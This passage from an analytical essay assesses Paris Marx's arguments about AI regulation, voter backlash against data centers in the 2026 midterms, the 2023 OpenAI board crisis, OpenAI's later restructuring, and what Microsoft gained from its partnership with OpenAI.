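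### Did interest in regulation fade, as it did for crypto?

Marx's prediction failed its first test quickly. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act less than three weeks after he made it.

U.S. federal policy did loosen in 2025, but no bubble had burst. Investment was still growing, as Marx's own remark about trillions of dollars shows. The administration that loosened the policy wanted more AI, faster, which is almost the opposite of what happened in his crypto comparison.

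Interest in regulation didn't disappear either. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted down a ten-year ban on state AI rules after months of lobbying, according to Politico's *Trump and Big Tech lose in the latest jockeying over AI regulation*. A second attempt to override state laws failed in December, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. President Trump then issued an order against state rules anyway. But in a May 2025 survey cited in Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), more than 70 percent of likely voters had wanted both state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy.

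Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that AI-focused political groups had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, had raised over $100 million from backers who wanted faster development and lighter regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) described candidates who favored AI safety rules as still "far from silenced" after that month's primaries. This spending fits poorly with both Marx's theory and his prediction. If safety rules were only a harmless distraction, the industry's investors would have less reason to pay for a campaign against regulation.

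### Resistance from the places that host data centers

Marx now puts more hope in voters than in the officials who listened to Altman. In the November 2026 midterms, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The next day, Marx (2026) argued in *US midterms delivered a blow to tech's AI ambitions* that the tech industry may have lost even more than Trump had. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after promising a moratorium on data center construction. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro won reelection after taking data centers out of the state's fast-track approval process. Voters in ten states also decided ballot measures on data centers, and Marx reads the results as an "overwhelming mandate" for a crackdown.

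A year earlier, data centers had been a niche issue in a handful of local fights, according to Merchant (2026), in *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections. Ft. Paris Marx*. But by August, worries about electricity prices, water and jobs crossed party lines, as Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) described. Marx also complained to Goodman (2026), in *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, that companies unable to connect to the grid were building gas plants on site.

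Marx cites an NBC News exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that figure doesn't show which party the issue helped. Candidates from both parties had been backing away from data centers since the summer, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), and Trump's unpopularity was helping Democrats everywhere. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, also saw a role for data centers in a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. The ballot measures are better evidence of voters' views than any of these races, because those votes were only about data centers.

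The campaign also tested Marx's idea that fear of the future crowds out attention to the present. Warnings of extinction reached a huge audience in September 2026, but anger about data centers was still a leading issue in the November election, so one worry didn't displace the other, at least among voters. Marx may still be right about officials who hear mainly from executives.

Marx expects companies to keep trying to build data centers while making more concessions. Amazon has already said it will stop using non-disclosure agreements for data center projects, and other companies are promoting cooling systems that use less water. Local opposition has power over construction because a county can refuse a permit without settling any argument about AGI, but it has much less power over what a chatbot tells its users. The duties Marx wants for products like ChatGPT would still have to come from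 the legislatures that Altman has been lobbying.

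## What does Marx think the 2023 firing revealed about who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI's directors had more direct power over Altman than any legislature has, because they could dismiss him. They fired him on November 17, 2023, but he returned five days later. Marx concluded in two Disconnect pieces, an essay published on November 20 and a note written after Altman's return, that Altman had become more powerful and that Microsoft would benefit. He has published little about OpenAI's governance since, so his case rests mainly on what he wrote that week.

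### Five days in November

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that the board could fire him and added, "I think that's important." The directors fired him on November 17. Their statement said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job, but gave no examples. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) called the statement "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit in protest.

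On Sunday night, after talks about Altman's return had failed, the board hired Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped start the ouster, signed it too.

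Aspan (2023) wrote in Fortune on Tuesday that the firing was "a rare reversal of the usual power dynamics" between purpose and profit. OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. The new board's members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman.

### What Marx thought Microsoft had gained

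Marx wrote his essay between Nadella's announcement and Altman's return. He argued that Microsoft already had most of what it needed from OpenAI without owning it, and that appearing to be only a partner protected Microsoft from regulators.

Marx had made a similar argument about Google in February 2023. He thought ChatGPT's apparent threat to Google's search business helped the company, because Google could release its own AI faster without attracting much scrutiny. He noted in Disconnect that by November, Microsoft's search engine Bing had still not taken market share from Google.

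Marx also reported that Microsoft employees had complained about cuts to in-house AI spending and about having no access to the inner workings of OpenAI's technology. This makes Microsoft look more dependent on OpenAI than in charge of it. Marx thought the arrangement suited Microsoft anyway, because it still brought customers to Azure. Microsoft had missed its chance to dominate the web and then mobile phones, and it didn't want to miss whatever came next.

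The essay then turns to Microsoft's data centers. Microsoft said it had more than 200, and it had recently announced nine more in Australia, six in Malaga, Washington, and three each in Greece and around Hyderabad, India. Its projects had already caused disputes in Chile, the Netherlands, New Zealand and parts of the United States, often over water and energy. Marx thought excitement about AI was distracting people from this expansion. The expansion was public, since Microsoft reported its capital spending to investors every quarter, but the boardroom story got far more coverage. By 2026, voters cared a great deal about the construction.

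The essay's account of Altman was out of date within two days. Marx wrote that Shear's appointment meant Altman "would definitely not be returning to OpenAI", and that Microsoft now had "the face of the generative AI boom". Others were more careful. Big Technology's *Sam Altman To Microsoft*, written the same day, asked whether Altman would join Microsoft. Castor (2023), in *Pivot to AI*, cited Marx on the business of renting out computing and argued that Microsoft's ideal outcome was for Altman to return to OpenAI.

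Marx's premises support Castor's conclusion better than they support his own. If Microsoft benefited from keeping OpenAI at arm's length, hiring Altman and hundreds of his staff would have ended that advantage. Regulators would have seen one of the world's largest companies absorb the leading AI developer, and Microsoft would have had to take responsibility for whatever the team released.

In a Disconnect note written after Altman's return, Marx said Altman had "wiped his rivals off the board" and made it hard for anyone to depose him or even question his plans. Marx thought there was little to add to what he had written about Altman on Monday: "his power has increased and Microsoft is poised to benefit". The prediction about Microsoft was fairly safe, since it would have held whether Altman worked there or at OpenAI. The remark about rivals was slightly too strong, because D'Angelo stayed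 on the board and Altman didn't regain his own seat until March 2024.

The note referred readers to his podcast interview with Mike Isaac, released on November 23, for the bigger picture. The Tech Won't Save Us description lists Microsoft's benefits from the partnership as a topic but doesn't separate Marx's views from Isaac's.

### Why did the directors lose?

Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, pointed out that the directors didn't need anyone's consent to fire Altman, including Microsoft's. That was legally correct, but almost everyone at OpenAI was threatening to leave. The threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs and the servers to continue their work. If they had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company with hardly any staff.

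This is the best argument that commercial power mattered more than the nonprofit's authority. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its job offer greatly weakened the directors' position. Marx didn't make this argument in his essay, which doesn't mention the staff letter.

The employees also had money at stake. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* credits Altman's comeback to Microsoft's help and a staff revolt, and notes that the employees had billions of dollars in equity to sell. Those shares would have been worth much less if OpenAI had collapsed. Some employees surely also admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and nobody can say how many would have joined the revolt without the shares. Either way, Microsoft didn't need to plan the revolt, and Marx himself wrote that the firing had "blindsided" the company.

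Money explains Altman's return much better than it explains his firing. The directors said the problem was honesty, a complaint they could have made about a chief executive with no investors. Helen Toner, who voted to remove him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a long New Yorker investigation that Altman had made a pact with Brockman and Sutskever to step down if both ever asked him to. All three confirmed it, though Brockman called it informal. The directors were alarmed when they found out, because choosing and removing the chief executive was their job, and Altman had in effect given himself a "shadow board". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, judged the investigation mostly fair.

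A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the same investigation is better evidence for Marx's view than anything in Marx's own essay. The merge-and-assist clause in OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-minded rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's first investment, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher there and now the head of Anthropic, asked Altman to protect this clause above all his other safety demands. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. Microsoft could therefore have stopped OpenAI from keeping one of its main safety promises, through a contract and without a seat on the board. The episode also supports the directors' complaint about Altman's honesty, so the two explanations of the crisis overlap.

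Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, gave Marx a longer explanation in *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale*, a June 2025 episode of Tech Won't Save Us. In her account, OpenAI's first problem was hiring. It couldn't match Google's salaries, so it used its nonprofit mission to attract researchers. About a year and a half later, its leaders decided to get ahead by training existing methods on far more data and far larger computers. They then needed capital more than idealists, so they created the for-profit arm and took Microsoft's money. Marx's essay doesn't explain that OpenAI depended on a rich partner because it had chosen a method only rich companies could afford.

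Hao, who had interviewed more than 90 people from OpenAI, warned Marx that "we cannot just understand this through the lens of money", according to StationLM's transcript of the January 2026 replay. She traced the firing to distrust of Altman and to a conflict between colleagues who thought AGI would bring utopia and others who feared it would destroy humanity. She didn't fully side with the directors, who she thought had made mistakes and explained too little. She was most troubled that a handful of people were making such consequential decisions, whichever side won.

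Marx said little in this exchange. He said that the public had heard that Altman "was done wrongly", partly from journalists such as Kara Swisher, and he called Hao's answer "really well put". In his new introduction to the replay, he said that governments were putting public money behind Altman's vision, which let Altman keep "commanding a ton of power". Marx had written mainly about what Microsoft gained from Altman in 2023, but by 2026 he was also describing governments as a source of Altman's power.

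### What happened to nonprofit control?

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank and others, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding* (O'Brien, 2024). The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, reported that the money would turn into debt if OpenAI didn't become a for-profit business within two years. This is more direct evidence of investors shaping OpenAI's governance than the events of 2023, because it tied the terms of the funding to a change in structure. Marx covered the round in a newsletter roundup headlined "What the OpenAI funding round reveals about tech", but doesn't seem to have written an essay on the restructuring that followed.

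That December, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. In May 2025 it dropped that part of the plan (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). On October 28, 2025, it completed a reorganization that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the corporation, and Microsoft received about 27 percent.

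Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, compares the three arrangements:

| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit control the company? | Yes, including its management | No | In safety and security decisions, and it alone appoints the company's directors |

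OpenAI argues that the Foundation is still in charge. It appoints the company's board, and its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, according to Longterm Wiki. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Taylor, who chairs the board, said that as OpenAI succeeds the stake will be worth more, "which the nonprofit will use to fund its philanthropic work". But a foundation can be rich without restraining the company it owns shares in. The power to appoint directors is a better argument for control, since directors can replace a chief executive.

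Critics doubt that the Foundation would use that power against Altman. When OpenAI retreated in May 2025, Axios wrote in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) that a future board could in theory fire him again, but that he had made this "extremely unlikely" because he now had much tighter control of the nonprofit's board. Marx made nearly the same point in his note after Altman's return. Such control would also count as capture of company governance.

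Mowshowitz also objects to the financial terms. Under the old cap on investors' returns, profits above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he estimates that the nonprofit gave up more than $250 billion, and perhaps over $500 billion, by accepting an ordinary stake. These estimates depend on OpenAI becoming enormously profitable, but so does the $130 billion valuation that OpenAI's defenders use.

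Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who opposed the restructuring, explained in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had rejected the December 2024 plan and forced major concessions. He still called the end of the nonprofit's exclusive control over AGI a "poignant loss" for the public. The attorneys general's intervention is hard to reconcile with Marx's view that commercial power outweighs the nonprofit's legal authority, because it made OpenAI and its investors accept less than they wanted even with billions of dollars at stake.

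In court, Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of swindling him and betraying OpenAI's founding mission, and sought more than $130 billion, according to Roytburg's *Musk vs. Altman* (2026). He promised to give any award to the nonprofit. At the trial in Oakland, his lawyer told the jury that "the defendants stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk "didn't get his way" and had wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, as The Next Web reported. On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors sided with OpenAI and Altman after less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

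The verdict strengthened Altman again by removing a threat to the new structure. But it is little evidence of who controls OpenAI now, because the case was about what the founders had owed Musk. Even if the foundation acquired its powers lawfully, it might never use them.

### Did Microsoft benefit?

Financially, Marx's forecast was right. In 2026 OpenAI raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI's gigantic new funding round renews fears about the company's profitability*. New shares dilute existing stakes, but even a fifth of OpenAI would be worth about $170 billion at that valuation, compared with the $11 billion total of the two big investments Microsoft had announced by early 2023.

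But Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has loosened. In the October 2025 deal, it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing and any claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware. It kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that AGI has arrived, whichever comes first. Amazon, Azure's biggest competitor, reportedly invested in the 2026 round, and it announced an expanded partnership with OpenAI on the day opening statements began in the Musk trial. Altman sent a video message because he was in court, according to the Associated Press' *Musk and Altman show up for opening statements in trial* (2026).

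This matters for Marx's argument because he thought the partnership's main value to Microsoft was the customers it drew to Azure and away from Amazon. OpenAI did promise to spend $250 billion on Azure as part of the deal, according to XAGI Labs, so Microsoft was compensated for giving up its monopoly on OpenAI's business. *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reads the terms much as Marx might have. But Microsoft now has to share its most important AI partner with its largest cloud rival, so it no longer has strong control over OpenAI.

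Marx also made the broader point that cloud companies profit when society uses more computing, and this has held up better than his focus on Microsoft. Two years after his essay, OpenAI was planning about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, more than 30 times the $44 billion a year at Microsoft that had alarmed him. Much of the demand for computing now comes from OpenAI, and Amazon and other suppliers profit from it along with Microsoft.
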